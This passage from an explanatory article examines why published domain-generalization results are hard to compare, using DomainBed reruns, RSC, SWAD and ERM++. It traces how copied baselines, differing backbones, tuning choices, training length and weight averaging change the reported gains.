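# Why published comparisons of domain-generalization methods are hard to trust

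## What does a domain-generalization paper compare, and what can differ between two papers?

Domain generalization (DG) in machine learning means training a model on labelled data from several sources so that it predicts well on a source that wasn't in its training data. Each source is called a domain and has its own data distribution. For example, a domain might be one hospital's scans or one camera's photographs. DG matters because models often lose accuracy when the data change. A model trained on scans from one hospital may work well there but badly at another.

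Researchers have proposed many methods for domain generalization. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) reviewed about a hundred articles from one decade. Papers that introduce a method usually report that it beats the earlier ones. To judge such a report, a reader needs to know what the paper compared and what else changed along with the method.

### The task and its plainest solution

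*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, a dataset that became the field's usual test case. It holds 9,991 images in four domains (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch) and seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. The task is to train a network on three domains, such as photos, paintings and cartoons, and use it to classify images from the fourth, in this case sketches.

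Li and colleagues thought earlier domain-generalization datasets were too easy because they held only photographs. They compared networks trained and tested on the same domain with networks trained on the other domains. On average, the cross-domain networks lost 20.2% on PACS and 10.0% on VLCS, an older dataset containing only photographs.

The plainest way to attack the task is to ignore the domains. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) pools all the training data and looks for the predictor *f* with the smallest average loss:

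$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d} \ell\big(f(x_i^d),\, y_i^d\big), \qquad n = n_1 + \dots + n_D$$

Here *D* is the number of training domains, domain *d* supplies *n_d* examples, *x* is an image, *y* is its label, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. Li and colleagues wrote a slightly different objective that averages within each domain and then across domains, so a small domain counts as much as a large one. Their ERM baseline, which they called "Deep-All", beat every earlier DG method in their VLCS comparison. ERM has been the usual baseline since.

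Domain-generalization researchers want a small expected loss on the test domain. Yu, Zhang and colleagues state the goal this way in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. Researchers can't minimize this loss directly because they have no test-domain data during training.

DG is stricter than unsupervised domain adaptation, in which the learner gets labelled data from the training domains plus unlabelled inputs from the test domain. If the test domain in PACS is sketches, a domain-adaptation method can train on unlabelled sketches, while a DG method gets no sketches at all. It therefore has to assume that something stays the same between the training domains and the unseen one. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) points out that without such shared structure there would be no basis for transfer.

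### The methods

The main families of methods differ in what they assume stays the same across domains, or in how they try to make training depend less on the quirks of particular domains.

Feature alignment splits the network into a featurizer, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which takes those numbers as input. It adds to the ERM loss a penalty that grows as the feature distributions differ more between training domains. CORAL compares the means and covariances of the features, and MMD uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a more general distance between distributions. DANN trains a second network to predict the domain from the features, while the featurizer is trained to make that prediction fail. DANN and CORAL come from domain adaptation, where they could align training data with test data, but in DG they can only align the training domains with each other.

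Invariance penalties allow features to vary across domains but encourage a stable relationship between features and labels. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) seeks features for which the same linear classifier is optimal in every training domain. VREx approximates this by penalizing the variance of the loss across domains, since a model that relies on a domain-specific shortcut should do well in some domains and badly in others.

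GroupDRO reweights the domains during training and does not directly alter the features. It gives more weight to domains with a larger current loss, so training focuses most on the domain where the model performs worst.

*Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposed representation self-challenging (RSC), which is based on feature suppression. At each step, RSC computes how strongly the score of the correct class responds to each feature, sets the most influential features to zero, and trains the network to classify with the rest. Huang and colleagues compare this to a child who decides that cats have chubby faces and stops looking, until a teacher asks for more differences and she notices the ears.

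Weight averaging combines network weights saved during ordinary training, either as training runs or afterward. SWAD trains with ERM, saves the weights at many successive steps, and uses the validation loss to choose the stretch of training over which to average them. The average is meant to lie in a flat region of the loss, where a change in the data harms performance less.

Several of these methods reduce to ERM when the weight on their alignment or invariance penalty is zero.

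### How a results table is built

Domain-generalization papers measure accuracy by leave-one-domain-out testing. For PACS, the researcher trains a model on art, cartoon and photo, tests it on sketch, then repeats the process with each of the other domains held out. The paper reports the four models' accuracies and their unweighted average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did this in DomainBed, a public testbed they built to run many methods under one protocol. Their ERM scored 84.7% on art, 80.8% on cartoon, 97.2% on photo and 79.3% on sketch, for an average of 85.5%.

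Most papers repeat the exercise on several datasets. DomainBed has seven, and later work draws heavily on the same list:

- Colored MNIST: 70,000 handwritten digits in red or blue, with a two-way label. The colour cue that works in two of the domains points the wrong way in the third.
- Rotated MNIST: the same digits in ten classes, turned by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees, with one domain per angle.
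- PACS: the photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches described above.
- VLCS: 10,729 photographs in five classes from four older collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09 and PASCAL VOC 2007).
- OfficeHome: 15,588 images of 65 kinds of object, as art, clipart, product pictures and real photographs.
- Terra Incognita: 24,788 photographs of wild animals in ten classes, from camera traps at four locations.
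- DomainNet: 586,575 images in 345 classes and six domains, from infographics and quick drawings to real photographs.

These datasets pose different problems. In the first version of the DomainBed paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), ERM scored 10.0% on the reversed domain of Colored MNIST. This is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, because the network had learned to predict the label from the colour, and that domain reverses the relationship between them.

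A final column often averages over the datasets, again without weights, so DomainNet counts the same as PACS despite being almost 60 times its size. In the 2021 version, ERM's scores range from 40.9% on DomainNet to 98.0% on Rotated MNIST. People quote the average of all seven datasets, 66.6% for ERM, when they rank methods.

Authors often copy the numbers for rival methods from the papers that proposed those methods, because rerunning every rival takes a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues disclosed that they did this. Because earlier papers had reported results on different small networks and datasets, they compared RSC with the competitors' "reported performances" and grouped the rows by backbone, the pretrained network that a method starts from. The backbones were AlexNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, three image networks in rising order of strength.

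Comparing scores from different backbones can reverse the ranking of two methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compiled published PACS scores into one list with no column for the backbone. In it, JiGen, a method that adds a jigsaw-puzzle task to training, has 80.51% and MASF, a meta-learning method, has 75.21%. But the table of Huang and colleagues shows that JiGen's score is for ResNet-18 and MASF's is for AlexNet. When both use the same backbone, MASF leads, by 75.21% to 73.38% with AlexNet and by 81.03% to 80.51% with ResNet-18. Even then, the experiments may differ in other ways.

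### What can differ

An experiment's setup is everything in it apart from the method under test. The backbone is only the easiest part to spot. For example, two groups ran RSC on PACS with a ResNet-50, but their setups had little else in common. In the table, a hyperparameter is a value set before training, such as the learning rate or the share of features to drop.

| | Huang and colleagues | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz |
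|---|---|---|
| Baseline on PACS | 83.29%, credited to an earlier paper | 85.5%, their own ERM run |
| Augmentation (random changes to training images) | crops that keep 80–100% of the image, flips, occasional greyscale | crops of random size and shape, flips, colour jitter, occasional greyscale |
| Training | 30 passes over the data, fixed starting learning rate | learning rate and batch size drawn at random and selected |
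| Tuning of RSC | a few values per setting, tried one setting at a time on PACS with ResNet-18 | 20 random draws of all hyperparameters for each test domain |
| Selection | best average accuracy on the PACS test domains | accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, in the main comparison |
| Repeats | mean of five runs | mean of three full repeats, with a standard error |

Huang and colleagues tried six values for the share of features to drop and kept the one with the highest average accuracy over the four held-out domains, the same domains reported in the final table. Choosing a value this way can raise the reported accuracy, though how much is a general question about selection rules. A reader who saw only the final accuracies would not notice the choice.

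Papers can also differ in ways that this pair does not, such as in their choice of baseline, which can make the same method's improvement look small or large. On PACS, the method of Li and colleagues scored 69.21%, 2.2 points above Deep-All and 10.5 points above a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, run on fixed, precomputed features. Both baselines pool the training domains, but only Deep-All retrains the network.

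The choice of backbone can affect accuracy more than any other difference between two papers. In Huang and colleagues' tables, baseline accuracy on PACS rises almost 12 points, from 71.52% with AlexNet to 83.29% with ResNet-50, without any DG method. The pretrained weights can also differ, since two copies of the same network may have been pretrained on different images, or on the same images with and without labels.

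Differences in how papers split their data are even harder to see. Li and colleagues kept 10% of each training domain for validation and tested on the entire held-out domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz split every domain 80/20 and reported accuracy on the larger part. Earlier papers usually made every Rotated MNIST domain by rotating the same 1,000 digits, so the test digits also appeared in training at another angle. DomainBed instead divides all 70,000 digits among the angles, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

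Papers also use different metrics. Li and colleagues used average precision for one VLCS comparison and accuracy for the rest, and Huang and colleagues added top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as right if the true class is among the five best guesses. Each repeated run starts from a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, and a mean over five seeds shows little about how much results vary by chance unless the paper also reports the spread.

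A shared protocol removes many of these differences, and Napoli and Borin describe DomainBed's as the de facto standard. Some differences remain because, as Yu and colleagues note, researchers can still narrow the range of hyperparameters they search, and could use test results to decide where to narrow it.

### Splitting a published gap

A little algebra makes the problem precise. Write A(*m*, *s*) for the accuracy of method *m* in setup *s*, and *b* for the baseline. A paper runs its new method in its own setup *s*₁ and copies the baseline from a paper with setup *s*₂. The gap it publishes is A(*m*, *s*₁) − A(*b*, *s*₂). Adding and subtracting A(*m*, *s*₂) gives

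$$\underbrace{A(m,s_1)-A(b,s_2)}_{\text{published gap}} \;=\; \underbrace{A(m,s_2)-A(b,s_2)}_{\text{same-setup gain}} \;+\; \underbrace{A(m,s_1)-A(m,s_2)}_{\text{setup difference}}$$

The same-setup gain is what the method adds when nothing else changes. The setup difference is the change in the method's own score from running it in *s*₁ instead of *s*₂. A table of copied numbers contains only the left-hand side. A gap of two points could be a gain of two with no setup difference, no gain with a setup difference of two, or a loss of three with a setup difference of five. Telling these cases apart requires A(*m*, *s*₂), but the experiment that would measure it was not run for the table.

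Huang and colleagues reported 87.8% for RSC on PACS, which is 2.3 points above DomainBed's 85.5% for ERM. When RSC was rerun in DomainBed, it scored 85.2%. The 2.3-point lead therefore combines a same-setup gain of −0.3 points with a setup difference of +2.6 points. The rerun has a standard error of 0.9 points, so the −0.3 is indistinguishable from zero, but RSC no longer leads ERM.

We can also split the gap using the other setup, by adding and subtracting A(*b*, *s*₁). Huang and colleagues report that RSC beats its baseline by 4.5 points, and that baseline is 2.2 points below DomainBed's ERM, so the total is again 2.3. (The 4.5 counts as a same-setup gain only if the baseline, which they credit to an earlier paper, shared their setup.) Both calculations are correct, but RSC gains 4.5 points in one setup and about zero in the other, so the second result alone does not show that RSC does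 nothing.

The accuracies by domain give a hint of why:

| PACS, ResNet-50 | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, Huang and colleagues | 86.2 | 78.7 | 97.7 | 70.6 | 83.3 |
| RSC, Huang and colleagues | 87.9 | 82.2 | 97.9 | 83.4 | 87.8 |
| ERM, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 84.7 | 80.8 | 97.2 | 79.3 | 85.5 |

RSC gained 12.7 points on sketches and no more than 3.5 on any other domain, so most of its advantage came from fixing the older baseline's weakness on sketches. DomainBed's ERM, which doesn't use RSC, scored 8.7 points higher on sketches than that baseline, so it had much less of that weakness to fix. Colour jitter may explain some of the difference, since sketches are the only domain without colour, or the tuning may explain it. We can't tell which from these three rows.

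A method can also gain less in a new setup because its hyperparameters no longer suit the network, or because the new implementation is worse than the original. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge this and say that stronger implementations might lift some methods above ERM. They found that no method beat ERM by more than one point on average, but they limit this claim to their own setting and let readers judge how relevant that setting is.

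## What happened when fourteen methods were rerun under one protocol?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran ERM and thirteen rival methods, including RSC, in DomainBed. The study was a turning point because it gave all of them the same networks, data and tuning, whereas earlier papers had often copied each other's numbers. The July 2020 version covers nine methods and 45,900 trained networks. The version published in 2021 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, covers all fourteen methods and 58,000 trained networks.

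### The design

In the 2021 study, every method used the same small convolutional network on the two MNIST datasets. On the other five datasets, every method started from the same ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet (about 1.2 million labelled photographs), and trained with the same augmentation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also froze the ResNet's batch-normalization layers, which rescale features using the statistics of each training batch. Batches from different domains have different statistics, and earlier work had found that this harms DG methods.

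For each method and each test domain, they drew 20 hyperparameter settings at random, trained a model with each, and used a selection rule to pick one of the models. Learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay varied for every method, including ERM, and the other methods' own hyperparameters varied too. For example, the weight of IRM's penalty was drawn from 0.1 to 100,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. The main selection rule was training-domain validation, which picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains.

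Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times, each time with new hyperparameter draws, starting weights and data splits. When papers repeat only the final training with new seeds, their error bars leave out the variation from the hyperparameter search. In the 2020 version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz worry that method A might beat method B only because the random search happened to find better hyperparameters for A.

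This design requires 26,040 models just to test 14 methods on the seven datasets' 31 domains, with 20 draws and three repeats. Most of the other models are presumably for leave-one-domain-out validation, a selection rule that requires training extra models with a second domain held out.

### The results

The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets under training-domain validation, from the 2021 version.

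| Method | What it changes | Average (%) | Minus ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | aligns means and covariances of features | 67.5 | +0.9 |
| SagNet | randomizes image style and keeps the content | 67.2 | +0.6 |
| Mixup | trains on blends of images (and labels) from different domains | 66.7 | +0.1 |
| MLDG | uses meta-learning to practise adapting between training domains | 66.7 | +0.1 |
| ERM | nothing | 66.6 | 0 |
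| MTL | gives the classifier a summary of the domain as a second input | 66.2 | −0.4 |
| DANN | trains features that hide the domain | 66.1 | −0.5 |
| ARM | like MTL, with a separate network to compute the summary | 66.1 | −0.5 |
| RSC | drops the most influential features | 66.1 | −0.5 |
| CDANN | like DANN, but within each class | 65.6 | −1.0 |
| VREx | penalizes differences in loss between domains | 65.6 | −1.0 |
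| IRM | seeks features with one optimal classifier for all domains | 65.4 | −1.2 |
| GroupDRO | gives more weight to domains with a large loss | 64.8 | −1.8 |
| MMD | aligns whole feature distributions | 63.3 | −3.3 |

Four of the other methods scored above ERM and nine scored below. None of the four differences in their favor was significant in a t-test at the 0.05 level, though a t-test with only three repeats has little power. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point, and they advise practitioners to use ERM or CORAL.

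"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" states that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any selection rule, but its own results put CORAL 1.8 points ahead under leave-one-domain-out validation. The one-point limit also depends on including the two MNIST datasets, where nearly equal scores shrink the average differences between methods. All fourteen methods score between 97.6% and 98.2% on Rotated MNIST, and all except ARM score between 51.4% and 52.1% on Colored MNIST. Over the other five datasets, CORAL leads ERM by about a point and a quarter. Its clearest lead is on OfficeHome, where it scores 68.7% against ERM's 66.5%, with a standard error of 0.3 on each score.

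The large losses at the bottom of the table come mostly from DomainNet, the largest dataset. ERM scores 40.9% there, against 33.9% for IRM, 33.6% for VREx, 33.3% for GroupDRO and 23.4% for MMD. MMD's score has a standard error of 9.5 points, which suggests that training failed in at least one of the three repeats. Without DomainNet, VREx would be 0.1 points above ERM instead of a point below, and the other three would trail by less than a point. So the invariance methods did about as well as ERM on the other datasets, which is better than the overall ranking suggests.

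### ERM against published scores

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also claim that their ERM beats the published state of the art. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for their claim about the rerun methods.

The best published competitors on four datasets were DIVA on Rotated MNIST (97.2%), G2DM on VLCS (75.9%), RSC on PACS (87.8%) and DDAIG on OfficeHome (65.5%). Their results average 81.6%, while ERM averages 81.9%. ERM wins on three datasets and loses on PACS by 2.3 points. In one respect the test is hard on ERM, since it is a single method compared with the best published result on every dataset.

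But each of these comparisons is between results from different setups, the practice DomainBed was built to replace. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that ERM did well partly because they used a ResNet-50 where some earlier papers used a ResNet-18, a change that raised their own ERM by 3.7 points on average. The comparison ERM loses is with RSC on PACS, and RSC's published score there also comes from a ResNet-50. The Rotated MNIST data probably differ too, because DomainBed builds its own version of that dataset. Without Rotated MNIST, ERM's lead shrinks from 0.3 points to 0.1.

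The claim also became weaker between the two versions. In July 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that ERM was state of the art on all datasets, and their ERM score on PACS was 85.7%, against a best published score of 84.5%. RSC appeared the same month. By 2021, their list of published PACS results included three methods that beat ERM (RSC, DSON and EISNet), and they claimed only that ERM was state of the art on average. Their ERM score on OfficeHome also dropped from 67.5% to 66.5% between versions, a change larger than CORAL's overall lead.

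Differences in network size don't affect the comparison between rerun methods. CORAL scored 0.9 points more than ERM in DomainBed, and both had the same network, images, augmentation, number of draws and selection rule. There may still be other reasons to doubt the result.

### RSC on three datasets

RSC shows how much the two kinds of comparison can disagree. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also list its published scores on VLCS (75.4%) and OfficeHome (63.1%), so we can split the gap there in the same way as on PACS:

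| RSC against DomainBed's ERM | Published gap | Same-setup gain | Setup difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | +2.3 | −0.3 | +2.6 |
| VLCS | −2.1 | −0.4 | −1.7 |
| OfficeHome | −3.4 | −1.0 | −2.4 |

In published scores, RSC is much better than ERM on PACS and much worse on OfficeHome. When both methods are run in the same setup, RSC is slightly worse on all three datasets. The difference between the two methods varies across datasets by 5.7 points in the published scores and by 0.7 points in the shared setup, so nearly all of the apparent variation comes from differences between setups.

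A rerun doesn't always make a method look worse. In DomainBed, RSC scored below its published number on PACS but above it on the other two datasets, perhaps because the published scores for those two came from smaller networks. On all three datasets, the rerun brought RSC close to ERM.

### Objections to the rerun

A negative result holds only for the setting where it was obtained. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz agree, and add that no one could rigorously prove a claim like "method X does not outperform ERM" without specifying an exact setting. They therefore explain their choices, publish the code and invite others to improve on the results.

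At least one of those choices, the number of training steps, affected the results. DomainBed trains for 5,000 steps, which is less than two passes over the data on DomainNet. In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) found that this was too short for ERM to converge. With 15,000 steps, ERM's accuracy on DomainNet rose from 40.9% to 44.0%. IRM, VREx, GroupDRO and MMD trailed ERM mostly because of their results on DomainNet, and we can't tell from the short runs how much of that gap was due to slow learning. Longer training might have helped them more than it helped ERM, or less.

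Another objection is that a tie with ERM may tell us little, because many of these methods can imitate ERM, for example with a penalty weight of zero. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves give this as the reason most rivals come close. RSC can easily imitate ERM by dropping only a small share of the features, which Huang and colleagues note barely affects the model. DomainBed draws that share uniformly between 0 and 50%, so a search with 20 draws has about an 88% chance of including one below 5%. Training-domain validation may well select such a draw, since it rewards accuracy on the training domains, as ERM does.

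If that happened, the study tested whether the methods help when tuned this way, not whether a strong penalty can ever help. The distinction matters on Colored MNIST, where IRM beat ERM by 0.5 points under training-domain validation but by 9.9 when selection used labelled data from the test domain. IRM also isn't guaranteed to imitate ERM. On average, about three of its 20 draws had a penalty weight below 1, and it still lost 7 points on DomainNet.

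Inventors are most likely to object that someone else tuned their method badly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz checked whether 20 hyperparameter draws were enough by running 100 for ERM on PACS, and accuracy didn't improve (85.2%, against 85.5% with 20). This suggests that 20 draws are enough for ERM, which has four hyperparameters to tune, but it is weaker evidence for DANN, which has at least eight more.

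A rerun can also differ from the original method because the paper leaves out implementation details. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) describes such a case in RSC. One variant of RSC drops the image regions that most influence the score of the correct class. A ResNet averages its features over the whole image after the last convolutional layer, so every region at that layer has the same influence, and the variant has no basis for choosing which to drop. The official code avoids this problem by using gradients from an earlier layer, but Huang and colleagues don't mention this in their paper, so anyone who reimplemented RSC from the paper alone would have built something different.

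For RSC we can partly test the objection, because the same work also reports five runs of the official code on PACS with a ResNet-18:

| RSC on PACS, ResNet-18 | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 96.0 | 83.4 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 85.1 |
| Official code, mean of five runs | 93.7 | 80.4 | 77.5 | 80.8 | 83.1 |

The inventors' own code fell two points short of the inventors' own result. Chance is an unlikely explanation: even if we take the best of the five runs separately for each domain, the average is only 84.2%. The shortfall is close to the 2.6 points that RSC lost in DomainBed with a ResNet-50. The networks differ, so this doesn't prove that DomainBed treated RSC fairly. It does show that the published score was hard to reach even without anyone else's implementation or tuning. (Sketch accuracy, where RSC had its largest published gain, came out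 almost exactly as published.)

A method's inventors could also contribute their own code to DomainBed. The project's page, Facebook Research's *DomainBed* (2020), credits the ARM code to the user zhangmarvin, presumably Marvin Zhang, ARM's first author. ARM beat ERM by 4.7 points on Colored MNIST but still finished half a point behind it on average. That result can't be attributed to an outsider misreading the paper, though a good implementation doesn't guarantee good search ranges.

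The objection still applies to methods that no one has checked in this way, but the burden of proof now falls on whoever raises it. Someone who thinks DomainBed understates a method's performance can add better code or wider search ranges and run it again, which was never possible with a table of copied numbers.

### Methods that later beat ERM

The DomainBed maintainers have added many methods since 2021, and the project page lists eighteen entries beyond the original fourteen. But as late as July 2024, the page still listed the October 2020 results as current. So researchers who want to show that their newer method beats ERM usually run it themselves and copy DomainBed's scores for the other methods, which means differences in setup can again affect the comparison.

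SWAD is a good example because Cha and colleagues both copied ERM's scores and ran ERM again. SWAD averages the weights over a stretch of training that begins when the validation loss stops falling and ends once the loss has stayed above 1.3 times its value at the start of that stretch (1.2 times on VLCS) for six consecutive checks. Cha and colleagues used the same data splits and kind of network as DomainBed, but a smaller hyperparameter search and three times as many training steps on DomainNet.

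| | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, copied from DomainBed | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| ERM, rerun | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| SWAD minus rerun ERM | +3.9 | +1.8 | +3.0 | +2.2 | +2.5 | +2.7 |

Cha and colleagues report that SWAD gains 3.6 points over ERM, using an ERM score copied from DomainBed. Their own ERM run scores 0.9 points higher than DomainBed's, so the gain within the same setup is 2.7 points. More than half of the 0.9-point difference comes from DomainNet, where ERM also benefits from the longer training. The 2.7-point gain is still three times CORAL's lead in the original study (which averages over a different set of datasets), and SWAD is ahead on every dataset.

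The paper reports two different gains for SWAD over ERM on PACS. The gain is 3.9 points in the main table but 1.8 in a separate experiment, where ERM scored 85.3% and SWAD 87.1%. For that experiment, Cha and colleagues set aside extra test data from the training domains, which left less for training. ERM still scored higher than its 84.2% in the main table, so the main-table score may have been an unlucky result.

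Much of SWAD's advantage over simpler averaging comes from how it chooses the stretch of training over which to average weights. On PACS and VLCS together, averaging about ten sets of weights from the last 1,000 steps gives 81.6% accuracy. Averaging the weights from every one of those steps gives 81.7%. Averaging at every step and also using the validation loss to choose where the stretch starts and ends gives 83.0%.

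For weaker methods, whether there is much gain at all depends on the baseline. SAM, an optimizer that also looks for flat regions of the loss, averages 64.5% in the same paper, which is 1.2 points above the copied ERM but only 0.3 above the rerun. The DG methods DMG and MetaReg both have published scores of 43.6% on DomainNet, which is 2.7 points above DomainBed's ERM but 0.4 below an ERM that trained for longer. MixStyle, which mixes the style of different images during training, did worse than ERM when Cha and colleagues reran it, gaining a point on PACS but losing 7.2 on OfficeHome and 10 on DomainNet. They did not invent MixStyle, so this result is open to the same doubts as other reruns by outsiders.

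SWAD's success is consistent with what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found about alignment and invariance penalties. SWAD minimizes the same pooled loss as ERM and uses the domain labels only to put images from every domain into each batch, so one could also call it a better way of doing ERM. When Cha and colleagues added CORAL to SWAD, the combination reached 67.3%, only 0.4 points more than SWAD alone. However, they used CORAL's default hyperparameters, and a search might have found better ones.

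## How strong does the baseline have to be?

SWAD's lead over ERM shrank by a quarter when Cha and colleagues ran ERM themselves instead of copying its score. A useless new method can look like progress over a poorly run ERM baseline if it comes with better training.

### How baselines end up too weak

The easiest way to end up with a weak baseline is to copy an old score. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) takes its ERM scores from the 2021 DomainBed paper and its SWAD scores from the SWAD paper. Authors also copy from different sources, so the score reported for ERM varies between papers. Over the five DomainBed datasets not based on MNIST, *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) lists ERM at 63.3%, *DGSAM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) at 63.8%, and *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) at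 64.2%. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists ERM at 83.8% and Fishr, a method that matches the variance of gradients across domains, at 85.5%. Fishr's 1.7-point lead disappears if ERM's score is taken from DomainBed, where it is also 85.5%.

Copying baseline scores from earlier papers also introduces mistakes. Vuong and colleagues list ERM's score on VLCS as 73.5%, but DomainBed reports 77.5%, and the average that Vuong and colleagues give in the same row is correct only with 77.5%. In one table, Teterwak and colleagues put DomainBed's four PACS scores for ERM, which average 85.5%, next to an average of 84.2% from the SWAD paper.

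Another cause is short training. Teterwak and colleagues plotted accuracy on held-out data from the training domains and found that on most datasets it was still rising when earlier papers stopped. It levelled off by 20,000 steps on the smaller datasets and by 60,000 on DomainNet. (VLCS was an exception, with little to gain from longer training.)

Additional training steps matter most when only the new method gets them. Vuong and colleagues proposed subspace representation alignment (SRA), which aligns features across domains only among images that get similar predictions. They trained SRA for 15,000 steps on DomainNet, but the ERM result they list is DomainBed's, which used 5,000. SRA scores 1.3 points higher than that ERM on average, and more than half of this difference comes from DomainNet, where SRA is 3.6 points ahead. The ERM that Cha and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps scores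 only 0.5 points lower than SRA on DomainNet and 0.4 lower on average.

Default settings can hold ERM back in a less obvious way. Vuong and colleagues fixed the learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay and searched only over SRA's two penalty weights, trying three values for each. This gave them nine settings to choose from for SRA but only one for ERM, which has no penalties.

The last cause is a general-purpose trick applied to the new method but not to the baseline. In recent domain-generalization papers, this is most often weight averaging.

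### Weight averaging, and why ERM needs it too

Training changes a network's weights a little at every step. Weight averaging leaves the training alone and keeps a second copy of the weights, which is the running mean of everything since some starting step. If θ₁, θ₂, … are the weights from that step on, the update is

$$\bar\theta_k = \bar\theta_{k-1} + \frac{1}{k}\big(\theta_k - \bar\theta_{k-1}\big), \qquad \bar\theta_1 = \theta_1.$$

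The next training step continues from θ_k, not from the average. The average replaces the trained weights only at the end, leaving a single network of the usual size.

*Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (2025) describes this as a cheap substitute for an ensemble, in which several networks each make a prediction and the predictions are averaged. A short expansion shows when the substitution works. Let *f*(θ) be the network's output for some image, and expand it around the average weights:

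$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\theta_i) = f(\bar\theta) + \nabla f(\bar\theta)\cdot\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta_i-\bar\theta)}_{=\,0} + \text{second-order terms}$$

The middle term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero. So the averaged network predicts almost what the ensemble would, if the weights are close enough for the second-order terms to be small. But the weights shouldn't be nearly identical, since an ensemble of near-copies gains almost nothing over a single network.

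Weight-averaging methods differ in which weights they average. The original method, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), first trains the network almost fully, then continues with a high or cycling learning rate and saves the weights every few passes over the data. It usually averages fewer than ten sets. Cha and colleagues point out that this can't work well with DomainBed's short training on DomainNet, which is one reason SWAD saves the weights at every step. ERM++ also averages every step, but it starts near the beginning of training and continues to the end. Including the early weights moves the average closer to the pretrained network.

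None of these versions changes the loss, so any method in the field can use them, including ERM. Suppose that a paper reports a new method *m* with averaging *w* and compares it with a plain baseline *b*. The gap splits into two parts:

$$A(m{+}w) - A(b) = \underbrace{A(m{+}w) - A(b{+}w)}_{\text{left for the method}} + \underbrace{A(b{+}w) - A(b)}_{\text{due to averaging}}$$

Readers can't separate a method's gain from SWAD's without the score of ERM + SWAD. Vuong and colleagues and Song and colleagues report that score, so readers can see how misleading the total gain over plain ERM would have been. Each method in the table is combined with SWAD, and the plain ERM score comes from the same paper as the method.

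| Method + SWAD | Average (%) | Minus plain ERM | Due to SWAD | Left for the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VREx | 64.9 | +1.6 | +3.6 | −2.0 |
| IB-IRM (IRM plus a penalty on the information in the features) | 65.1 | +1.8 | +3.6 | −1.8 |
| IRM | 65.4 | +2.1 | +3.6 | −1.5 |
| DANN | 66.8 | +3.5 | +3.6 | −0.1 |
| CDANN | 66.8 | +3.5 | +3.6 | −0.1 |
| DGSAM | 67.8 | +4.0 | +3.1 | +0.9 |
| SRA | 67.9 | +4.6 | +3.6 | +1.0 |

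All seven combinations beat plain ERM, but only two beat SWAD on its own. A paper that introduced DANN + SWAD and left out ERM + SWAD could have claimed a gain of 3.5 points for a method that contributes nothing. (For IRM, VREx and IB-IRM, most of the loss comes from DomainNet, as it did in DomainBed.)

Adding SWAD shrinks the lead of one successful method, DGSAM, but hardly changes that of the other, SRA. DGSAM is a variant of SAM, which looks for flat regions by moving the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computing the gradient there, and applying it to the original weights. Song and colleagues argue that the pooled loss can be flat where the individual domains' losses are not, because steep slopes in opposite directions can cancel when the losses are added. So DGSAM takes its uphill steps one domain at a time. It leads ERM by 3.4 points without SWAD, but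 by only 0.9 when both use it, probably because SWAD also finds flat regions. SRA's lead goes from 1.3 points to 1.0, though 0.4 would be a fairer figure for its lead without SWAD.

A gain of about one point therefore remains in each case, but the scores being compared don't quite come from the same setup. Song and colleagues copied SWAD's score from the SWAD paper, and Vuong and colleagues probably did too, since the SWAD scores they list are identical to the published ones. Vuong and colleagues also report 68.6% for an ensemble of SRA + SWAD networks trained with different seeds. They list no ensemble of plain SWAD networks for comparison, so readers can't tell how much SRA contributed to that score.

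### ERM++ piece by piece

With ERM++, Teterwak and colleagues (WACV 2025) tried to give ERM all such help at once. They kept ERM's loss and DomainBed's default learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay, but changed how long the network trains, on which data, from which starting weights, and how far its weights can drift from those starting values.

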